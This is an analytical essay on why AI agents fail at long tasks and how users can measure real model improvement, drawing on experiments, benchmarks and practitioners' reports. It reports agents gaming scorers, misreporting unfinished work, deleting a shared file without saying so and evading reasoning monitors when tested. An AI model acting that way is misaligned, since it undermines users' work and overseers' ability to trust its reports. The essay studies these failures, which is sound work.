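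Accuracy also got worse from turn to turn, contrary to the simple formula. The researchers scored each addition against the model's previous total, so an old mistake did not count again as a new one. The remaining possible causes were the growing length of the text and the errors in it. To separate them, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers so that the share of wrong ones ranged from none to all, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

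Even when the record of earlier turns contained no errors, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors to the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because a model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

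Making models larger fixed only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, however, stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right instead of continuing the text. It may also be because the software deleted their earlier reasoning between turns, so they approached each addition afresh.

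Simpler remedies worked less well. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the checking soon filled its context window, and Qwen3 sometimes made new errors while checking. A majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on older turns.

The researchers then gave reasoning models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. By the simple formula, GPT-5's score corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% per step and Gemini's to about 99.8%. Few ordinary exams could detect that difference. Without written reasoning,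 even the very large models failed beyond about six steps.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding numbers from a list is very different from a software project, and their scoring gave no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake. They also read records of failed attempts on three more realistic agent tests and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. For instance, one shopping agent kept rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages depend on the researchers' judgment, and an agent that repeats a bad search may just be unable to come up with a better one.

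Written reasoning doesn't fix every failure of this sort. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), asked more than a hundred versions of language models to count rows of identical letters. Each counted reliably up to its own limit and then abruptly lost track, often answering with a round number such as 500. A constant error rate would have made accuracy decline gradually. Reasoning versions used several times as many tokens but did hardly any better, and some did worse. In the adding task, the words are all different, so a reasoning model can copy them out one by one and note the total as it goes, but a row of identical letters has no such differences to help it keep its place.

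Dai and Fan's conclusion that models have no general ability to follow rules seems too strong, since people also lose count of long rows of letters, and an agent with tools could count them with one line of code. Another of their results may matter more for long tasks. GPT-5.4 mini made more counting errors when it also had to solve a reasoning or coding problem than when it was given irrelevant code of the same length. An agent on a long job has to do something similar when it works on a bug while keeping track of earlier instructions.

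### Five explanations and how to separate them

The explanations based on accumulated slips and self-conditioning both depend on the model being able to do each part of the task if it started that part fresh. But long tasks may also differ in kind from short ones. A one-minute programming task is often a ten-line function with an obvious right answer. An eight-hour task involves design choices, and a month's work usually includes finding out what somebody wants. A model with poor judgement would fail more often as tasks got longer, even if it never made a slip.

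Long tasks also tend to need specialised knowledge. Many of METR's longest tasks are cryptography or machine learning problems, which require know-how that is hard to look up. Models seem to have good knowledge of those two fields, so missing knowledge probably explains failures in other fields better than failures in these.

The fifth explanation is poor time management. Someone with eight hours to get the best result from a machine-learning experiment has to decide how long to spend on each idea and when to give up on it. Models are poor at judging how long their work takes, and they often persist with a failing approach.

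Training may lie behind all five, because developers can write and run short practice tasks much more cheaply than long ones. But that wouldn't tell a user what to do about a particular failure. Changing one thing at a time might:

| Explanation | What to change | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated slips | Nothing: run the same task many times | Attempts fail in different places, and some succeed |
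| Self-conditioning | Restart halfway, once with the earlier errors left in and once with them corrected | The corrected version does better, though the text is equally long |
| Poor judgement | Spell out what a good result looks like | Success rises even though the work is just as long |
| Missing knowledge | Supply the specialised method | Success rises on tasks that need that method and not on others |
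| Poor management of time | Show the time remaining and set a rule for dropping an approach | Success rises with no new information about the subject |

These tests partly overlap. A detailed description of a good result may give away the method, and a model that restarts halfway has a second chance to choose a better plan. Existing evidence rules out slips as the only cause, because otherwise GPT-5 would sometimes have passed the tasks it failed every time, and time horizons would not differ so much between fields. METR's November tests give some direct evidence that poor judgement is also a cause, but they don't show how much of the failure on ordinary long tasks comes from it.

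### Eleven attempts at one problem

Repeated attempts at a single hard problem show more closely what goes wrong. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, the mathematician Naskręcki examined eleven attempts by one leading model at a problem he had contributed to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The answer is a large whole number, and the official solution has seven steps. The model could not carry anything over from one attempt to the next, and each attempt used roughly 100,000 tokens of reasoning or more. One attempt produced the right number.

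Naskręcki, who prepared the analysis with Claude Code, describes a "last-mile" problem, in which the model finds most of the pieces but can't put them together. His table of steps partly supports this. (His overall scores don't quite match the table, which is the better guide.) Every attempt made at least some progress on the first two steps. Between them, the ten failures fully worked out four of the seven steps and partly worked out the other three. Combining their work would still have left substantial mathematics to do, namely recognizing that the objects in the problem belong to a special class, finding the formula for counting them, and finding a symmetry that simplifies the final calculation.

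The table also shows that the simple formula doesn't describe this kind of work. If the steps were independent, the chance of completing all seven would be the product of the shares of attempts that completed each one. That product is about one in 93,000, yet one attempt in eleven succeeded. Eleven attempts are a small sample, but the gap is enormous, probably because the steps depend on one another. Only the successful attempt fully recognised the special class, and it was also the only one to complete the counting formula and the symmetry argument. An attempt that misses such an idea may continue for another 50,000 tokens without making an error and still make no progress.

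This makes repetition useful, because each new attempt gives the model another chance to find the idea, but someone still has to identify the attempt that worked. Agreement between attempts would have been a poor way to choose. In three of the failed attempts, the model guessed the answer from small cases, and all three guesses were between 6.4% and 6.8% too high. In two others, it answered zero. The model's stated confidence would have been no better a guide, since in the successful attempt it called its answer "our best guess". It had written a program to compute the number but could not run it for the full-sized case. Without the official answer, a mathematician would have had to check the reasoning behind that program or find a way to run it.

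## Recognising the mistakes that persist

To learn which mistakes persist, someone has to do the same kind of work with successive generations of models and keep notes, because repeated attempts by one model can't show which mistakes its successors will still make. In August 2025, and again a year later, Pixton wrote down how much language models helped his mathematical research.

### One mathematician, a year apart

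In 2025 Pixton found models useful for writing short programs to test examples, finding relevant papers, and formatting, but unhelpful for proving things, reading papers and learning mathematics. He thought this was because some outputs were easier to check than others. It is easy to see whether a diagram looks right. A human proof usually has a few recognisable weak points, where the writer asserts something important without a firm justification, but the error in a model's proof could be in any line. In one proof he saw, the model treated odd and even values of a number n separately. Partway through the even case, it stated that n/2 was odd, which is true when n is 6 but false when n is 8. This extra assumption made the problem trivial. He also wrote that models used only standard techniques and were no use for finding mathematical errors in papers.

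By August 2026, Pixton considered models good "sanity checkers". When he is unsure of a statement, he writes it out in full and asks whether there is a counterexample, a flaw in his set-up or a simple proof. Often the writing alone clears up his confusion. A serious reply can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask just before a break. He can see at a glance whether the model has found something, so a useless reply wastes little of his time. This task differs slightly from the one models failed at in 2025, but both depend on detecting that something is wrong.

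The models' explanations have improved much less. In 2025 he complained that models wrote inaccurate summaries and mixed up definitions after a follow-up question or two. In 2026 he finds their mathematical writing either bloated with unimportant details that it doesn't separate from the important ones, or so compressed that it is wrong or meaningless. He considers reading a model's summary of a paper one of the most dangerous ways to use a model, because the summary may leave out a condition that the main theorem needs.

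Overall, he doubts that models speed up his research by more than about 15%. That sounds like a poor verdict on the models, but it depends heavily on how he spends his time. If a share f of someone's work becomes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If programming and literature searches take up 13% of a mathematician's time and a model does them instantly, the mathematician works about 1.15 times as fast (1/0.87). A far better model would not raise that figure unless it also helped with the other 87%. For Pixton, the rest of the work is mostly coming to understand the mathematics himself, by thinking about it or talking to colleagues. He believes that in 2026 some conversations with models began to help with this too, though only a little.

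Other mathematicians report much larger gains. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes early adopters who did in a day work that would once have taken weeks or months. Pixton expects people's experiences to differ this much, since they work on different problems in different ways. His figure is also an average over all his research, whereas the magazine describes cases where the models succeeded.

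The failed four-step proof that a model gave Pixton in 2026 shows that one answer can both help and waste time. In hindsight, he thinks he should have used the small observation in the first step and ignored the other three steps, each of which relied on a believable but unsupported lemma (an intermediate claim). He spent days on the proof, but would have spent only minutes if the lemmas had been obviously false.

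Useful observations like that one are rare in his experience. He still thinks such requests are worth making, mainly because the first paragraph or so of an attempt may show him another way to look at the problem.

### Reports from other kinds of work

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), started out more sceptical. In 2024 he got so little help from models that several people suspected he was using them badly. One of them looked at a programming problem with him and concluded that it was harder than most. In 2025 he thought heavy users were mostly moving backwards.

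In 2026 he changed his mind about part of the work, as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could now write all the code for his daily experiments on the inner workings of neural networks. He was also about 80% confident that two mathematical problems he and a colleague had offered prizes for had been solved, both with heavy use of models and Lean. But he still found Claude's interpretations of experimental results and its suggestions for what to try next mostly useless. He could tolerate faulty code because he could usually see from the graphs when something was wrong. Another user warned him that newer models are better at making a bad output look correct, for instance by changing how they measure it without saying so.

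A programmer who used Claude Fable and Opus 4.8 in 2026 had a more frustrating time with a web page for displaying chatbot conversations, which scrolled to the wrong place. Fable wrote its own automated tests, concluded from them that the position needed a correction, and added more and more code to apply it. The programmer sent screenshots showing that the correction went in the wrong direction and named a built-in setting that would fix the problem, but Fable kept relying on its tests. It accepted that the page was still broken only after the programmer asked it for screenshots of the "fixed" version and then asked whether it had looked at them. Another company's model had reviewed and approved some of these changes, but only when Fable requested the review.

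Fable could fix other bugs in the project once the programmer supplied exact steps for reproducing them. The programmer estimated that finding those steps is about 90% of the mental work.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, drew similarly mixed reviews. According to 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), the early tester Theo Browne called it the worst model launch in OpenAI's history. But he also said that it catches problems other models miss when used as a reviewer, writes much better code, and occasionally finds a brilliant new solution. The article also reports that a test ran for seven days without progress.

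Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants, a problem he had thought developers had already fixed. The model was also very good at producing what an AI grader would reward, and it tended to do more than the user asked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". These reactions concern one model and came within days of its release, but they are consistent with Wentworth's view that models are much better at solving a problem than at deciding what the work requires.

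### The recurring mistakes

The same few mistakes turn up across these reports and in the earlier experiences of Luu and Lynch:

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A believable step with no support | The easy parts get full arguments, and the hard part gets a sentence or a result that doesn't apply |
| Persistence with a failing approach | Each attempt patches the one before, and the work grows without getting closer to the goal |
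| Misreading its own results | The conclusion goes further than the data, or the suggested next step doesn't follow from them |
| Trusting its own faulty tests over the user | Every test passes, but the user can still see the fault |
| Reporting unfinished work as done | The final message mentions no difficulty, but a file, a step or a whole feature is missing |
| Bloated or over-compressed explanation | Every detail gets equal weight, or an essential condition disappears |

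An older example shows the first mistake clearly. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter gave the fast version of GPT-5 a problem he sets for first-year students. The problem is to prove that any n + 1 different numbers chosen from 1 to 2n + 1 include two that share no divisor greater than 1. For n = 4, that means choosing five numbers from 1 to 9.

The model usually began well, grouping the numbers as {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} and a leftover 9. Neighbouring numbers never share a divisor greater than 1, so choosing both members of any pair finishes the proof. Otherwise, the five numbers must be one from each pair plus the 9. This case needs only one more line, because the first pair supplies either 1 or 2, and neither shares a divisor greater than 1 with 9. Sometimes the model left out the 9. At other times it relied on the false rule that an odd number never shares a divisor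 greater than 1 with an even one, although 9 and 6 are both divisible by 3. In dozens of attempts, Vatter never saw it finish correctly, yet the same model could outline a sound proof that half of all prime numbers have the form x² + 3y², a problem that takes years of study.

Vatter calls such passages "proof-shaped filler". The reasoning version of GPT-5 often began with the same flawed proof, then found the error, failed to repair it, started again and succeeded. Checking its own work was enough on a short problem. Pixton's lemmas came a year later, in a proof where neither he nor the model could quickly tell whether the claims were true.

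Mistakes may persist because of the software around the model as well as the model itself. When a task involves more text than the model can read at once, the software often replaces earlier material with a summary. *Current Limitations of LLMs* points out that this summary can preserve a wrong assumption, which the model then struggles to question even when new evidence contradicts it. Self-conditioning, in which earlier errors lead to new ones, would make this worse.

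Misread results and misplaced trust in tests are closely related, because in both cases the model produced both the work and the evidence for it. Fable's tests and code contained the same mistake about the page. The video that misled Luu in 2025 came from an artificial browser that the agent had made. Independent evidence, such as what the user sees on their own screen, is less likely to share the model's error.

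### How often agents cheat

These stories show that the mistakes happen, but not how often, because nobody counted the jobs that went well. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has the same problem. It collects 3,607 incidents that users reported on public sites. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, and nobody verified the events. About 43% involve overeagerness, where an agent does too much, 17% involve destructive actions, and only 6% involve reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the task. About 41% of the incidents did no real damage, while 3.4% caused severe harm. The number of complaints could rise simply because more people use agents.

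Controlled tests can measure how often agents cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent can cheat by tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

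The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the results.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
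| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The models' cheating rates differ enormously between companies, although all the models were in use at about the same time. Cheating is therefore not an inevitable result of building a capable agent. But each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model could score 8% by cheating every time in two of them and never in the other 23. Someone whose work resembled those two scenarios would see much more cheating than the average suggests.

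The choice of test also matters a great deal. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published cheating rates from its cybersecurity tests, in which models search for a hidden string of characters under explicit rules. An automated monitor checked each model's reasoning and actions for steps outside the permitted scope. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) lists the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The rate does not fall steadily across the three OpenAI models.

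GPT-5.6 Sol went outside the permitted scope in 48% of cases in OpenAI's own test, about four times its rate in AISI's testing. OpenAI built its test around difficult or impossible tasks, which give an agent more reason to cheat because it may have no honest way to finish.

Whether an agent cheats also depends on what it sees its teammates do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, built on six leading models, that worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The behaviour carried over to new problems where agents had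 no earlier submissions to look at. There, 70% cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone may therefore not predict the rate for a team of the same agents.

### Rarer mistakes and hidden ones

The clearest improvement is that newer models break explicit rules less often. On the test where GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permitted scope 48% of the time, GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also ran both models through more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks based on its own staff's use, and GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often. These are the developer's own tests, but Gray Swan's low rates for the GPT-6.2 models also suggest improvement. Mowshowitz also cites results from the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment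 part of a test of professional work, against 9.3% for the previous best model. Much of that gain came from asking permission before acting and from protecting personal data.

Basic errors in code and short proofs have probably become rarer too. Wentworth now leaves his routine programming to Claude, and Pixton can use a model to check statements.

Incomplete reporting has got worse in at least one recent generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes "Blocker Deception", in which an agent's final report omits an obstacle it met, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the company's findings that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex reduce these omissions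 substantially.

Unreported failures can cancel out much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose an older model fails at 20 jobs out of 100 and reports the problem in 15 of them. The user receives 85 reports of success, of which 5 are false, or about 6%. A newer model fails at only 10 jobs but reports the problem in just 3, so the user receives 97 reports of success, of which 7 are false, or about 7%. The newer model fails half as often, but its reports of success are slightly less trustworthy.

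Asking a model about its cheating is an unreliable remedy. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in some runs GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns in its reasoning about a prohibited action, then took it anyway. AISI also warns that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect, so the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same.

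The falling rates may understate how often models cheat in ordinary work, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Better behaviour during tests probably can't explain the whole gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, but it makes the lowest scores the hardest to interpret.

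Unsupported steps in long arguments are harder to classify because nobody has measured how often they occur on the same research problems from year to year. Pixton's two sets of notes suggest that the errors have become less crude. In 2025 his example was a false statement about even numbers, which a careful reader could refute by trying n = 8. The three lemmas in 2026 were believable enough that a professional mathematician spent days on them.

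## Telling a better model from a bigger request

Users can see more failures with a better model than with the old one if they start giving it harder tasks. This change in the difficulty of requests, called a task-mix shift, can hide the model's improvement.

Suppose a programmer sends a model 100 requests a month, 90 short and 10 long. The model succeeds on 90% of the short requests and 40% of the long ones, so it fails on 9 short requests and 6 long ones, or 15% of the total. A new model succeeds on 97% of short requests and 75% of long ones. The programmer notices that long requests now tend to work and starts sending 70 long requests and 30 short ones a month. The new model fails on an average of 0.9 short requests and 17.5 long ones, so the failure rate rises from 15% to 18.4% even though the new model is better at both kinds of request.

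| Failure rate | 90% short, 10% long | 30% short, 70% long |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 15% | 45% |
| New model | 5.2% | 18.4% |

If the programmer had kept sending the old mix, failures would have fallen to 5.2%. The better model therefore lowered the failure rate by 9.8 points, and the harder requests raised it by 13.2, for a net rise of 3.4. With more than two sizes of request, the same split is

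change in failure rate = Σ w_old (f_new − f_old) + Σ (w_new − w_old) f_new

Here w is the share of requests of each size and f is the failure rate at that size. The first sum is the effect of the model, and the second is the effect of the mix of request sizes.

How much of the change in failures comes from the model and how much from harder requests depends on which mix of requests is used for the comparison. The old model would have failed 45% of the time on the new mix, so measured on that mix, the new model lowered the failure rate by 26.6 percentage points and the harder requests raised it by 30. A user who kept the old mix gains 9.8 points from the upgrade, while someone who now needs mostly long work gains 26.6. Neither figure measures the main benefit, which is that the programmer gets 52 or 53 long jobs done each month instead of 4.

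More ambitious requests can also distort a comparison between two current models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) keeps Claude Opus 5.5 as his default and uses the newer Claude Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or very long tasks, including the kind that "raises your ambitions". If he counted failures for each model, Fable would look worse than it is.

### Grading by whether a maintainer would accept the work

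Published tests get harder too, because models run out of room to improve on the old tests. FrontierCode, a programming test from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, got harder for this reason within five months of its launch in June 2026.

Older programming tests mostly count a change to a program as correct if it passes automated checks. Yet METR had found that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would often reject changes that pass. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore graded changes by whether a maintainer would merge them into the main version. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped build the 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and wrote down what they would require of a change.

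Some of their criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it, such as behaving correctly and leaving unrelated files alone. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability, so a score of 50% doesn't mean maintainers would merge half the changes. Cognition runs each model five times on every task at each reasoning setting and reports the average at the model's best setting.

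One task was to write a single function to handle every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for only the first line of longer warnings and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program behaves correctly, but any later change to how the function handles warnings will affect only the first line of these longer ones. The maintainer had made this flaw grounds for rejecting the code, and automated checks of the program's behaviour would have missed it.

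Other criteria don't require human taste. For instance, the software runs the tests the model wrote on the original, broken program. They should fail there, because a test that passes can't detect the fault. A language model grades qualities such as readability, so part of the score depends on another model's judgement. The task writers looked for weak criteria by trying to write bad solutions that would pass and good solutions that would fail.

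FrontierCode's results show how much a score depends on the choice of tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. Those averages imply that it scored roughly 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. Kimi K2.6, then the best open-source model on the test, scored roughly 4% on the hardest 50, 28% on the middle 50 and 79% on the easiest 50. Opus was about twice as good on the middle tasks, but someone with only easy requests would have had trouble telling the two models apart.

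Comparing models on the same tasks removes this problem. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest tasks, where Opus 4.8 had scored 13.4%.

In October, Cognition replaced the tasks. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1, and the grading is stricter. Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one. The model was the same, but anyone who followed only the scores would have seen a drop of 9.1 points, just as the invented programmer saw failures rise.

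Cognition raised its standards at the same time as it enlarged the tasks, so the shift in task mix doesn't account for all of the 9.1 points. Gemini 4 Argon lost 21.2 points in the same change of version, and Meta's Muse Wonder lost 22.7, so the 9.1 points can't serve as a general rate for converting old scores to new ones.

### A trial that contradicted its participants

Most users don't test models on fixed tasks and rely instead on their impression of how much a model helps. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of such impressions, which METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 programmers in the trial worked on large, mature projects with strict standards, to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed real tasks from these projects and forecast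 how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

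Screen recordings showed that when the programmers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why they thought it was faster.

The models in the trial are long out of date, and Becker and colleagues never claimed the slowdown would apply to later models or to unfamiliar code. But the trial is good evidence that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, even after weeks of using it.

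Differences in task difficulty also affected the trial. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer. By chance, the coin flips had assigned slightly harder tasks to AI, judging by forecasts the programmers made beforehand. Correcting for this reduced the figure to 19%. People who deliberately save their hardest work for AI should expect a larger imbalance than the one random assignment left here.

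The correction was possible because the programmers were fairly good at judging the size of a task. Their forecasts for work without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times, where 1 would be perfect. However, they misjudged how AI would change the time a task took.

A task can also grow after someone has defined it. The programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. Some of that may be wordier code for the same result, and some may be extra work they would otherwise have skipped. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether this contributed to the slowdown.

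### The tasks that programmers kept back

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and called them unreliable. With AI, tasks took the returning programmers an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero.

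The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the study because they feared having to do them by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

A few such omissions can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and a 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total time by about half, from 38 hours to about 19. If the programmer keeps the 20-hour task out of the study, the measured saving is 5%.

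For this reason METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models do speed programmers up materially. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large gains, compared with about 6% overall in METR's data. A programmer from the original trial wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that being slowed down had become much harder to believe with newer models. That may well be right, but the trial had shown such impressions to be unreliable. The follow-up makes a real speed-up by early 2026 likely, but gives little idea of its size.

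Some programmers also told METR that they had begun to choose tasks that suited their agents. This makes time saved a poor measure of value, because a programmer who saves 18 hours on a job that nobody would have done by hand gains only what the job was worth, which may be much less than 18 hours of pay. Others ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while one ran, so they could hardly say how long any single task had taken.

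### Keeping a private test set

METR says it could return to a simpler design in which people work on fixed tasks. A single user can run a small version by keeping a set of old requests and giving them to each new model. Mowshowitz mentions an informal way to do this, which is to rerun prompts such as "read this entire project and fix everything" whenever a stronger model appears. Rerunning a prompt tests the new model only if the user knows how earlier models did on the same project.

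The set should consist of consecutive requests, perhaps the last 30, saved with their files, the model's answers and a note of what was wrong with each. People tend to save memorable failures instead, which makes any new model look good. If the old model had an even chance on each of ten requests and failed them all, running the same model again would appear to fix about five. To avoid this, the user should run every request several times on both models before the developer withdraws the old one. But repeated runs can't replace a variety of requests, because models pass some tasks every time and fail others every time.

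With a set this small, comparing the models request by request is better than comparing their overall failure rates. Suppose the new model does better on eight of the 30 requests, worse on one and about the same on the rest. If the models were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 4% of the time.

A model may find the existing answer to an old request, either because it saw a published solution in training or because it looks one up during the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition keeps its tasks private and gives a score of zero to any run flagged for unfair use of the internet. A coding agent that can read a project's history may also find the finished work there, so the user has to restore the project to its earlier state and remove everything added since. A chatbot that remembers past conversations needs a fresh account or its memory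 switched off.

Users also get better at writing prompts, and the resulting gains can be mistaken for improvements in the model. Running the original prompt on the new model shows how much of the gain comes from the model, and running an improved prompt on the old model shows how much comes from the user. Testing the improved prompt on the new model is also useful, because instructions written to work around an old model's weaknesses may make a newer one perform worse. The software around the model should stay the same where possible, since a better agent can improve results even when the model hasn't changed.

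Standards tend to rise as models improve, so an answer that seemed impressive last year may get a poor mark today. Using Lu and colleagues' division between blockers and lesser faults, the user can write down in advance what would make an answer unusable, then mark old and new answers together, in random order and without the models' names. Any rise in standards then applies equally to both sets of answers.

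The test set shows how performance on old kinds of work has changed. To track how the mix of requests is changing, the user also needs to log new requests and estimate how many hours each would take a skilled person. The user has to make the estimate before the model starts, because a job that the model finished in six minutes looks easy afterwards. The estimates will be rough, so broad bands are enough, such as under half an hour, half an hour to two hours, two hours to a day, and more than a day.

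For each result, the log should record whether the user could use it without repairs, how long any repairs took and what errors were found later. Users should start each entry when they send the request, because someone who fills in the log at the end of the week will remember the successes and forget the attempts they abandoned after ten minutes. The log should count only errors found within a fixed period, such as 30 days after delivery. Otherwise, a model released last month will look more reliable than one whose mistakes users have had a year to find. Repair time also depends on how carefully the user checks the results, so a user who has come to trust a model may record fewer repairs because they have stopped checking.

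With a few months of entries, the user can do the calculation from the start of this section, multiplying the new model's failure rate in each band by that band's old share of requests. This works only for bands that held enough requests before. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Nobody would have a record of an older model attempting jobs like these, so the only way to compare is to give the older model the same jobs now and see how far it gets.

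## Checking open-ended work that no program can grade

To fill in such a log, the user has to find out which answers were right. Automated tests can check a program in seconds, but a person has to read a proof in ordinary prose, a research plan or a summary of forty papers. The time this checking takes often determines whether an ambitious request is worth sending.

Suppose a model claims success in a share q of its attempts, and a share r of those claims is right. A right answer is worth V hours to the user, and checking a claim takes C hours. The user checks only the claimed successes, so the average return per request is

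q(rV − C)

Suppose a model returns a claimed solution to half the problems it is given, and one in five of those solutions is correct. Each correct solution saves the user 10 hours. If checking a solution takes three hours, the user loses half an hour per request on average, since 0.5 × (0.2 × 10 − 3) = −0.5. If checking takes six minutes, the same model saves the user an average of 0.95 hours per request.

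A request saves time on average only if r is greater than C/V. Making the request larger doesn't help by itself. If a job ten times as large is worth 100 hours, takes 30 hours to check and succeeds as often, the average loss also grows tenfold, to five hours. Large requests save time when the work is much easier to check than to do, such as finding a bug that takes days to track down and a minute to confirm.

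The rule assumes that the check catches every wrong answer. If it misses a share m of them, and each missed one takes H hours to fix later, the return falls by q(1 − r)mH. Suppose the six-minute check misses half the wrong answers and each of those takes five hours to fix. The return then falls by one hour per request, which turns the gain of 0.95 hours into a loss of three minutes.

### From formal proof to a second opinion

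A formal proof in Lean gives the strongest check. It catches slips that readers miss, such as the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, a day after posting them, according to Retraction Watch. Lean also rejects failed proofs automatically, so nobody has to read them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems to settle in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem for each system. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), at a cost of at most about $10,000 per solution, and the others solved none.

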